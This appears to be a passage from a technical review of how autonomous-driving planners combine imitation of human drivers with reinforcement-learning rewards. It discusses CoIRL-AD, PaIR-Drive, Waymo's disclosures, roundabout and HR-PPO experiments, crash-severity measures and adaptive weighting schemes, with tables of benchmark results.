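Separate networks can help when the objectives concern different situations. A car may learn from recordings to wait at junctions and from simulated practice to join a motorway briskly. If both habits depend on the same weight, practice at merging also makes the car less likely to wait at junctions, which serves neither objective. But if people wait at a particular gap in traffic and the reward is higher for going, the objectives conflict in the same situation. Two networks would then give different answers, and the developer would still need a way to choose between them.

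At the best compromise between two objectives, their weighted gradients cancel, since otherwise another step would improve the total. Opposing gradients alone are therefore not evidence of a fault. In RAD, a single network trained on both objectives had fewer collisions than one trained on either alone.

### CoIRL-AD: two planners that compete

Zheng and colleagues trained CoIRL-AD without a simulator, using only the recordings in nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 urban scenes. One actor learns by imitation and another by reinforcement, both from the same camera features. A third network, called a world model, estimates what happens after a plan the human didn't follow by predicting the features the car would observe next. Reward updates change only the reinforcement actor and its critic.

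The two actors compete every 100 training steps, according to the reward each has accumulated:

1. If the scores differ by less than 1, both actors stay as they are.
2. If they differ by between 1 and 10, the loser's weights become the average of its own and the winner's.
3. If they differ by more than 10, the loser becomes a copy of the winner.

Imitation learning won most of the early rounds, and reinforcement learning won most of the later ones. The finished car runs only one planner, so it needs no extra computing time while driving.

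The objectives are less separate than this design suggests. The reinforcement actor keeps a small cloning loss, and its reward for each step of a plan is

r = (1 if there is no collision, otherwise 0) × exp(−‖a − aᴴ‖)

where a is the planned movement and aᴴ the human's. Copying the human exactly earns the maximum of 1 unless the human path itself registers a collision. The two actors therefore want nearly the same thing, and any conflict between them must come mostly from noisy exploration and mistaken value estimates.

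Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of combining the objectives. Displacement is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds.

| | Displacement | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.66 m | 0.22% |
| Both losses in one actor | 0.76 m | 0.23% |
| Alternating updates in one actor | 0.68 m | 0.28% |
| Imitation first, then reward | 4.22 m | 4.32% |
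| Separate actors, no competition | 0.72 m | 0.29% |
| Separate actors with competition | 0.63 m | 0.18% |

Separating the actors didn't help by itself, which suggests that conflicting gradients weren't the main problem. Without competition, the separate actors had more collisions than a single actor trained with both losses, and did worse than imitation alone on both measures. Separation helped only when the actors exchanged weights.

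The critic's estimates suggest why. Without competition, its predictions of future reward grew rapidly, because the reinforcement actor had found plans that the world model wrongly predicted would go well. With competition, the estimates levelled off. Copying weights from the imitation actor seems to reset the reinforcement actor whenever it goes wrong. Errors in the world model probably also ruined the version that trained on imitation first and reward second, so its failure is not evidence against fine-tuning in a proper simulator.

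Even competition improves displacement by only three centimetres over imitation alone, so the experiment needs repeating. When the researchers varied the weight of the cloning loss, displacement was 0.65 metres with no cloning loss, 0.70 with a weight of 0.0001 and 0.63 with 0.005. Such a small weight as 0.0001 is unlikely to do real harm, so differences of a few centimetres may be due to chance. A test in an unfamiliar city gives better support, although it is open-loop like the others. With training in Singapore and testing in Boston, competition reduced displacement from 0.93 to 0.70 metres and collisions from about 0.7% to 0.22%.

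### A separate branch for improving the plan

The planner in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, called PaIR-Drive, separates the objectives more completely. One branch learns to imitate, using an existing planner such as Transfuser. The other learns to improve a path it is given, which in training is the human driver's. It tries changes such as moving left or slowing down at successive steps of the plan, building a tree of alternatives, and learns from their NAVSIM scores through GRPO. When driving, the second branch receives the imitation planner's path instead, and another network predicts which of the resulting plans would score best.

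Its GRPO objective includes a KL term, but that term measures divergence from the branch's own previous version, so, like PPO's clipping, it doesn't keep the plans close to human driving. The path they start from and a limit on the size of each change do that instead.

| Transfuser | NAVSIM score | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Then GRPO on the same network | 87.9 | 100.0 |
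| With the separate branch | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| With the separate branch, best of six plans | 93.3 | 98.1 |

The separate branch scores 1.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, but it also has the tree of alternatives and the network that picks the final plan, so separation may not explain the whole gain. Without the tree, the best-of-six score fell from 93.3 to 88.8, only 0.9 above ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the plan-picking network to DiffusionDrive, a stronger imitation planner, raised its score from 88.1 to 90.2 without a reinforcement branch. Isolating the effect of conflicting gradients would require testing a single shared network with the same tree and plan-picking network.

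The branch learns from human paths rather than from one planner's output, so a developer can attach it to a different planner without retraining. Adding it raised DiffusionDrive's score from 88.1 to 91.2.

The separate branch also made the driving less smooth and less like a person's, even though the overall score was higher. On a stricter comfort measure in the newer version of NAVSIM, Transfuser scored 87.7 with imitation alone, 89.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.2 with the separate branch. The human drivers scored 90.1.

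The researchers present the branch as a way to correct bad human driving, such as running a red light. Given the recorded human paths, the branch raised the newer version's overall score from 90.3 to 91.9 across all test scenes, and from 50.0 to 60.8 in scenes where the human had scored below 80. The second gain is partly a selection effect, since almost any change helps in scenes picked for low scores. A low score also doesn't always mean bad driving, because a driver may have a good reason to leave the lane. But when a driver did run a red light, a planner with a separate reward branch can reject that example without losing what it learned from the others.

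The best NAVSIM scores are now close to the human score, which leaves little room to separate these methods. Human drivers score 94.7 on the benchmark's original version. PaIR-Drive reaches 94.0 with DiffusionDrive and the best of six plans, and *AutoVLA-D* (2026), a vision-language planner with optional GRPO, scores 92.0. Because the score doesn't measure resemblance to human driving, a planner could match the human score and still surprise other drivers.

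### What Waymo has disclosed about its cars

A company's research doesn't necessarily describe its products. Peng and colleagues tuned simulated traffic, not the software in Waymo's robotaxis. RAD and ReCogDrive have co-authors at the chip maker Horizon Robotics and the car maker Xiaomi, but both papers report benchmark experiments.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems built on one large foundation model: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic that evaluates driving. Large "teacher" versions help train smaller "student" versions, and Waymo states that the Critic's teacher models generate signals for this training. Those signals could be rewards for reinforcement learning, labels for supervised training, or a way to select good examples.

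Waymo's job advertisements are more explicit about methods. *Software Engineer Machine Learning* lists reinforcement learning and learning from demonstration among the AI Foundations team's current areas, and the work includes further training of foundation models. *Research Scientist Foundation Models for Reinforcement Learning*, a vacancy listed on The Rundown AI's job board, covers adapting such models to planning through reinforcement learning and reward design, to improve the whole fleet. The advertisements show that Waymo is working on both approaches and wants to deploy the results, but not whether its current cars use a policy trained with both, or what would keep such a policy close to human driving.

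*Waymo AI*, Gravell's personal summary of the 2025 post, treats the Driver, Simulator and Critic as the agent, environment and reward of one giant reinforcement-learning problem. This reading is plausible, but the Critic's role in evaluation doesn't prove it. Gravell also supposed that the separate system that checks the Driver's plans was not learned. Waymo (2026) has since described that system as AI-based and said that it monitors every path the Driver proposes.

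## What closeness to human driving costs and gains in safety

Every method for keeping a car close to human driving reduces the reward's influence, which could make the car less safe. In *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) conclude that imitating humans and driving safely are competing aims. Cornelisse and Vinitsky, however, report that their penalty made driving far more human-like with almost no loss of safety. These conclusions differ partly because Koeberle and colleagues compared learning methods, while Cornelisse and Vinitsky varied the weight of a single penalty.

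### A trade-off at a roundabout

Koeberle and colleagues trained policies on 1,200 recorded scenes from one German roundabout and tested them in 128 new scenes of 15 seconds each. The simulated car follows the recorded driver's route, and the policy decides only how far to move along it at each step, so the car can differ from the recorded driver only in pace.

One policy learned by PPO from a reward that penalized collisions and gave a small bonus for speed. Another learned by GAIL, a relative of MGAIL that rewards a policy when a classifier mistakes its driving for a human's. The researchers also combined the two rewards, either by adding them or with their own method, MOPPO, which adjusts the training step when the rewards conflict.

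The table shows collisions in replayed traffic and in reactive traffic, where the other cars follow an extended Intelligent Driver Model. A collision counts as a front collision if the other car is within a 60-degree cone ahead of the tested car. The "mixed" policies were trained in both kinds of traffic, and the others only in replayed traffic.

| | Position error, 15 s | Collided, replayed | Collided, reactive | Front collisions, reactive |
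|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.13 m | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| GAIL | 4.66 m | 40% | 78% | 27% |
| Rewards added | 6.11 m | 32% | 77% | 25% |
| MOPPO | 4.60 m | 28% | 66% | 24% |
| PPO, mixed | 6.38 m | 17% | 21% | 9% |
| MOPPO, mixed | 4.65 m | 10% | 32% | 12% |

The trade-off is clearest between PPO and GAIL. GAIL stayed much closer to the recorded drivers but collided more than twice as often in replayed traffic. This doesn't show that a car must become less safe as it becomes more human-like. Plain cloning was the worst method on both counts, with a position error of 13.16 metres and a collision rate of 86%, while the mixed MOPPO policy had the lowest collision rate in replayed traffic and was almost as close to the recordings as any other. Some of PPO's position error comes from the reward's design, because its speed bonus keeps rising up to 50 kilometres an hour, which is probably faster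 than most people drive round a roundabout.

The trade-off seems to return in reactive traffic, where the mixed MOPPO policy collides in 32% of scenes and the mixed PPO policy in 21%. But their front collisions differ by only about four scenes out of 128. Most of the 11-point gap comes from reactive cars hitting the MOPPO car from the side or behind. These reactive cars drive poorly, with a 20% collision rate even when they are the only cars in the scene.

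Training in mixed traffic reduced MOPPO's collisions in replayed traffic from 28% to 10% without making it less human-like. This was a bigger improvement than the researchers got from combining the rewards differently, so a policy that seems limited by the trade-off between safety and human-likeness may just need more varied training.

### Changing only the weight

Varying only the weight is a better test. Cornelisse and Vinitsky did this with HR-PPO, mostly in self-play on their 200 training scenes. At a weight of 0.06, their displacement measure fell from 1.32 to 0.54. The share of cars reaching their goals fell by about one percentage point, and the share leaving the road rose by less than one point.

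The paper's formula for displacement error takes the square root of the summed squared errors and divides it by the number of steps T, so the figures are √T times smaller than the root-mean-square error and are not average distances in metres. Over 64 steps, a value of 0.54 would mean a typical error of about 4.3 metres. The formula also exaggerates the error of cars that finish early, as unregularised cars tend to do, so the true improvement may be smaller than 59%. The gain in human-likeness is still real, because the average speed error, which doesn't have this problem, fell from 5.1 to 1.8 metres a second.

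The cost is less certain, but the penalty seems to make cars slightly worse at driving among copies of themselves. When the researchers trained each method ten times on 50 scenes, HR-PPO cars reached 91.1% of their goals on average, compared with 93.6% for PPO, and 5.1% left the road, compared with 3.5%. Both differences are nearly three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Among replayed drivers, HR-PPO cars reach more of their goals and collide less often than PPO cars, but they still leave the road more often. On unseen scenes, 9.25% of HR-PPO cars left the road, compared with 7.0% of PPO cars.

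Lu and colleagues varied the imitation weight in BC-SAC and found that a balance between imitation and reward worked best. In their main results, the combined method also failed less often in difficult driving than either cloning or reward alone, so staying close to human driving does not always reduce safety.

In RTR, λ multiplies the reward instead of the imitation term, so a larger value means less emphasis on human-likeness. Zhang and colleagues varied it along with the share of staged emergencies in training:

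| λ | Staged share | Collided, recorded scenes | Position error | Collided, staged scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.89% | 4.50 m | 12.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.38% | 5.50 m | 3.6% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.38% | 5.16 m | 3.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.52% | 5.10 m | 3.8% |
| 5 | 30% | 0.35% | 5.20 m | 4.1% |
| 5 | 70% | 0.56% | 6.10 m | 3.5% |

Adding the reward and the staged scenes cuts collisions in emergencies by about 70% and adds between 0.6 and 1.6 metres of position error. (The main comparison puts the imitation-only error at 5.0 metres rather than 4.5, which would make the increase smaller.) Changing λ from 1 to 10 makes almost no difference. One likely reason is that the reward is zero unless a car crashes or leaves the road, so once that is rare, the reward adds little to training, whatever its weight. Raising the share of staged scenes from 50% to 70% has a larger effect, adding almost a metre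 of position error with no clear difference to safety.

Wang and colleagues' NOMAD results form a Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both success rate and realism. Along this frontier, success in Singapore rises from 87% to 94% as realism falls by 0.012. Success rises from 72% to 88% in the transfer from Singapore to Boston and from 80% to 86% in the transfer to Pittsburgh, with realism falling by 0.011 in each. In Singapore, random driving scores 0.41 for realism and replayed human actions score 0.81, so a drop of 0.012 is only about 3% of that range.

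The policies on these frontiers all use a penalty weight of 0.08 and come from different points in training, so the frontiers show what a developer gives up by training for longer. The researchers chose 0.08 after a separate sweep of penalty weights, in which even the extreme settings did much better than the original cloned policy.

NOMAD's frontier is weaker evidence about safety, because a run can count as a success even if the car collides, and most of the remaining failures are timeouts. The extra seven points probably come mainly from more cars arriving in time rather than from fewer crashes.

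### More cars leave the road

The 2026 half-hour experiment gives the clearest measure of how much a penalty reduces performance. Cornelisse and colleagues tested each policy in 10,000 scenes with replayed traffic. The last column shows the share of scenes in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | All collisions | Left the road | No failure |
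|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With the half-hour anchor, collisions fall by 0.7 points and departures from the road rise by 0.8, so the share of scenes without a failure barely changes. At-fault collisions fall by more than total collisions do, but the extra departures count against that benefit. The rise in departures is unlikely to be due to chance, because it occurs with all four anchors.

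How much a road departure matters depends on how far the car goes over the edge. The simulator counts a departure whenever the car's outline touches a road edge, so brushing a kerb counts the same as driving into a ditch. The paper measures the severity of collisions but not of departures.

The recordings may explain the regularised policies' off-road rate. Replaying the recorded drivers' rounded actions in the simulator takes 1.2% of cars off the road, close to the rate for those policies. Some of these cases come from inaccurate maps or tracks, and others may be drivers cutting corners. The unregularised policy leaves the road less often than the replayed cars do, and the penalty seems to remove that advantage.

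The ten-minute anchor also raises total collisions, but only because collisions that don't count as the tested car's fault rise from 0.6% to 2.5%.

In the 200 most interactive scenes, this anchor doesn't raise the total collision rate. The ten-minute policy collides in 6.9% of replay tests, compared with 8.7% for the unregularised policy. Among rule-based cars, the two are about level, at 7.4% and 7.6%. So a very small anchor isn't always bad, but a developer can't rely on it.

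The larger anchors also help less in rule-based traffic than in replayed traffic. In the same 200 scenes with rule-based traffic, the unregularised car gets through 89.3% of tests without a failure, compared with 89.0% for both the half-hour and three-hour anchors and 90.8% for the 30-hour anchor. In replayed traffic, the corresponding figures rise steadily from 90.8% to 94.9%. The penalty still reduces at-fault collisions among rule-based cars, but it doesn't much increase the share of tests completed without a failure.

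### Crashes at lower speed

Collision rates treat a light touch in a car park the same as a head-on crash. To measure severity, Cornelisse and colleagues calculated the tested car's sudden change in velocity in each at-fault collision, written Δv:

Δv = 1.1 × (closing speed) × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the mass of the tested car and m₂ is the mass of whatever it hits. The factor of 1.1 allows for a slight rebound. For two cars of equal mass closing at 10 metres a second, Δv is 5.5 metres a second, or about 12 miles an hour. The paper treats a Δv of 15 miles an hour as the point above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially.

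| | Unregularised | Regularised |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 213 | 62 |
| Mean Δv | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Largest Δv | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Above 5 mph | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |

With the penalty, a typical crash is only slightly milder, but severe crashes almost disappear. The 2.0% figure is based on about one severe crash, though, and with so small a sample the true share could be as high as about 10%. The researchers probably left some of the 62 collisions out of this calculation, because one in 62 would be 1.6%, whereas the regularised car's published percentages all match whole numbers of crashes out of 51.

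The unregularised car's percentages match either 86 or 172 crashes, which would mean 20 or 40 severe ones. A fall from at least 20 severe crashes to one is a large improvement, even if the exact percentages are unreliable. The table's published shares for the unregularised car also imply a mean Δv of at least 2.5 metres a second, so the stated mean of 2.10 can't describe the same set of crashes.

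Δv estimates the danger to people in the tested car, not to anyone the car hits. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres a second changes velocity by only about half a metre a second. The crash would count as minor under this formula, although it could kill the pedestrian. The simulated scenes include pedestrians and cyclists, so separate figures for each kind of collision would be useful.

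The crashes are most likely milder because regularised cars drive more slowly. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, and about 6 metres from 10 metres per second. If lower speed accounts for most of the benefit, a developer might get much of it by adding a speed limit to the reward, without human data. Training an unregularised car to drive at the same average speed and comparing its crashes with those of regularised cars would test this.

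### When the two aims agree and when they conflict

Closeness to human driving helps most when safety depends on what other people expect. If people at a junction expect a car to wait, waiting is usually safest. Keeping a normal distance helps for the same reason, because drivers behind or alongside have learned how much room others leave. Researchers can't measure the size of this benefit in simulated traffic, because neither replayed nor rule-based cars form expectations.

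Staying close to human driving conflicts with safety when the human example is bad. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's agents, for example, copied off-road errors more often at higher penalty weights. The reward discourages those errors, but if the recorded drivers follow too closely without crashing, it does not encourage the policy to leave more room, and the penalty discourages it.

Human limits can cause the same problem as human mistakes. People take roughly a second to react to something unexpected, so recordings of sudden events often show the driver carrying on for that long. A simulated car can respond within a tenth of a second, but an anchor cloned from those recordings will pull it toward the human delay.

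Emergencies are a harder case because the recordings contain few examples of the right response. Suppose the car ahead stops suddenly, and braking hard is three standard deviations better than carrying on, on PPO's normalised scale. If the anchor gives hard braking a probability of 0.001, the best policy under forward KL with a weight of 0.075 brakes hard 97.5% of the time. Under reverse KL with a weight of 1, the largest SPACeR uses, the best policy brakes hard only 2% of the time. A weight that looks harmless in ordinary traffic could therefore be dangerous in an emergency, depending on the direction of the penalty.

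Selecting rare events from existing recordings may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on the highway clips in which an imitation policy had crashed or left the road. The policy did poorly in staged emergencies and also became worse at ordinary driving. They had only 465 clips to choose from, so the policy probably overfitted to a few situations.

Lu and colleagues had millions of segments and got better results by training on the difficult ones, but only up to a point. Cloning from the hardest 1% of segments instead of the hardest 10% raised the failure rate from 5.8% to 7.7% in the hardest tests and from 3.6% to 6.9% in unselected driving. The same change raised BC-SAC's failure rate less, from 2.6% to 3.6% in the hardest tests. With a reward, a policy can learn responses that are rare in the recordings, but it still needs plenty of ordinary human driving to learn from.

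### Changing the balance where it matters

A single fixed weight has to suit both a quiet street and an emergency. One alternative is to set a safety target and let training find the weight. If λ multiplies the safety reward, as in RTR, training could update it after each batch:

λ ← max [ 0, λ + η × (infraction rate − allowed rate) ]

where η sets how fast λ changes. If 2% of cars crash or leave the road and the developer allows 0.5%, λ rises. When the rate falls below 0.5%, λ falls again and imitation regains influence. An acceptable infraction rate is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.06, although it would still refer only to crashes in simulation.

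Zhang and colleagues chose RTR's fixed λ by hand. Lu and colleagues say they also had to choose the balance by trial and error, and they propose an explicit safety constraint as future work.

The balance can also depend on the situation. RTR does this in a simple way, imitating people in recorded scenes and using only the reward in staged emergencies. An older approach switches controllers when danger appears. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019) describes a system that imitates how people follow the car ahead but has a separate automatic-braking state for emergencies. Imitation alone didn't guarantee safety, and adding the braking state made the system safer. The braking state barely changed how closely one version matched human driving over several steps, with an error of 0.109 with it and 0.112 without. But the car's acceleration changed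 abruptly whenever the braking state took over, which could surprise the driver behind.

A smoother version would weaken the penalty wherever the anchor's predictions of human driving are uncertain. Koeberle and colleagues cite earlier work that uses the uncertainty of cloned expert policies to regularise reinforcement learning. This works only if the anchor's uncertainty rises in unfamiliar situations, and the small cloned networks in HR-PPO make very confident predictions even outside their training data. A traffic model might detect unfamiliar situations better, as might a group of separately trained anchors, whose disagreement would suggest that the recordings don't establish what a person would do.

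Cornelisse and colleagues suggest a third stage of training, in which the finished policy practises against selected adversarial human driving, with road users that don't respond to it. This would give the car experience of emergencies after it has learned ordinary habits. The developer would have to choose how strong the penalty should be during that stage, because a strong one might prevent the car from learning the unusual manoeuvres the stage is meant to teach.

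MOPPO leaves the weights alone and changes how training combines the two objectives. When their gradients conflict, it removes from each gradient the part that works directly against the other:

new g₁ = g₁ − g₂ (g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₂‖²

It does the same to g₂, then adds the results. In the two-weight network from the discussion of conflicting gradients, the imitation gradient was (3, 1) and the reward gradient, (−2, 2), was multiplied by 3. Adding them made imitation worse by 0.02 at each step. The correction changes the gradients to (2, 2) and (−2.4, 7.2), and a step of the same size then improves imitation by 0.08 and reward by 0.19.

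At the roundabout, MOPPO did better than adding the rewards, with a 15-second error of 4.60 metres instead of 6.11 and a collision rate of 28% instead of 32%. Over the first five seconds, though, adding the rewards kept the car slightly closer to the recording. MOPPO also collects separate batches of driving for each reward and estimates their future values separately, so the gradient correction may not explain the whole improvement. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the correction reduces both to zero and the policy stops changing, even if one objective is to avoid a crash and the other is to copy an unimportant habit.
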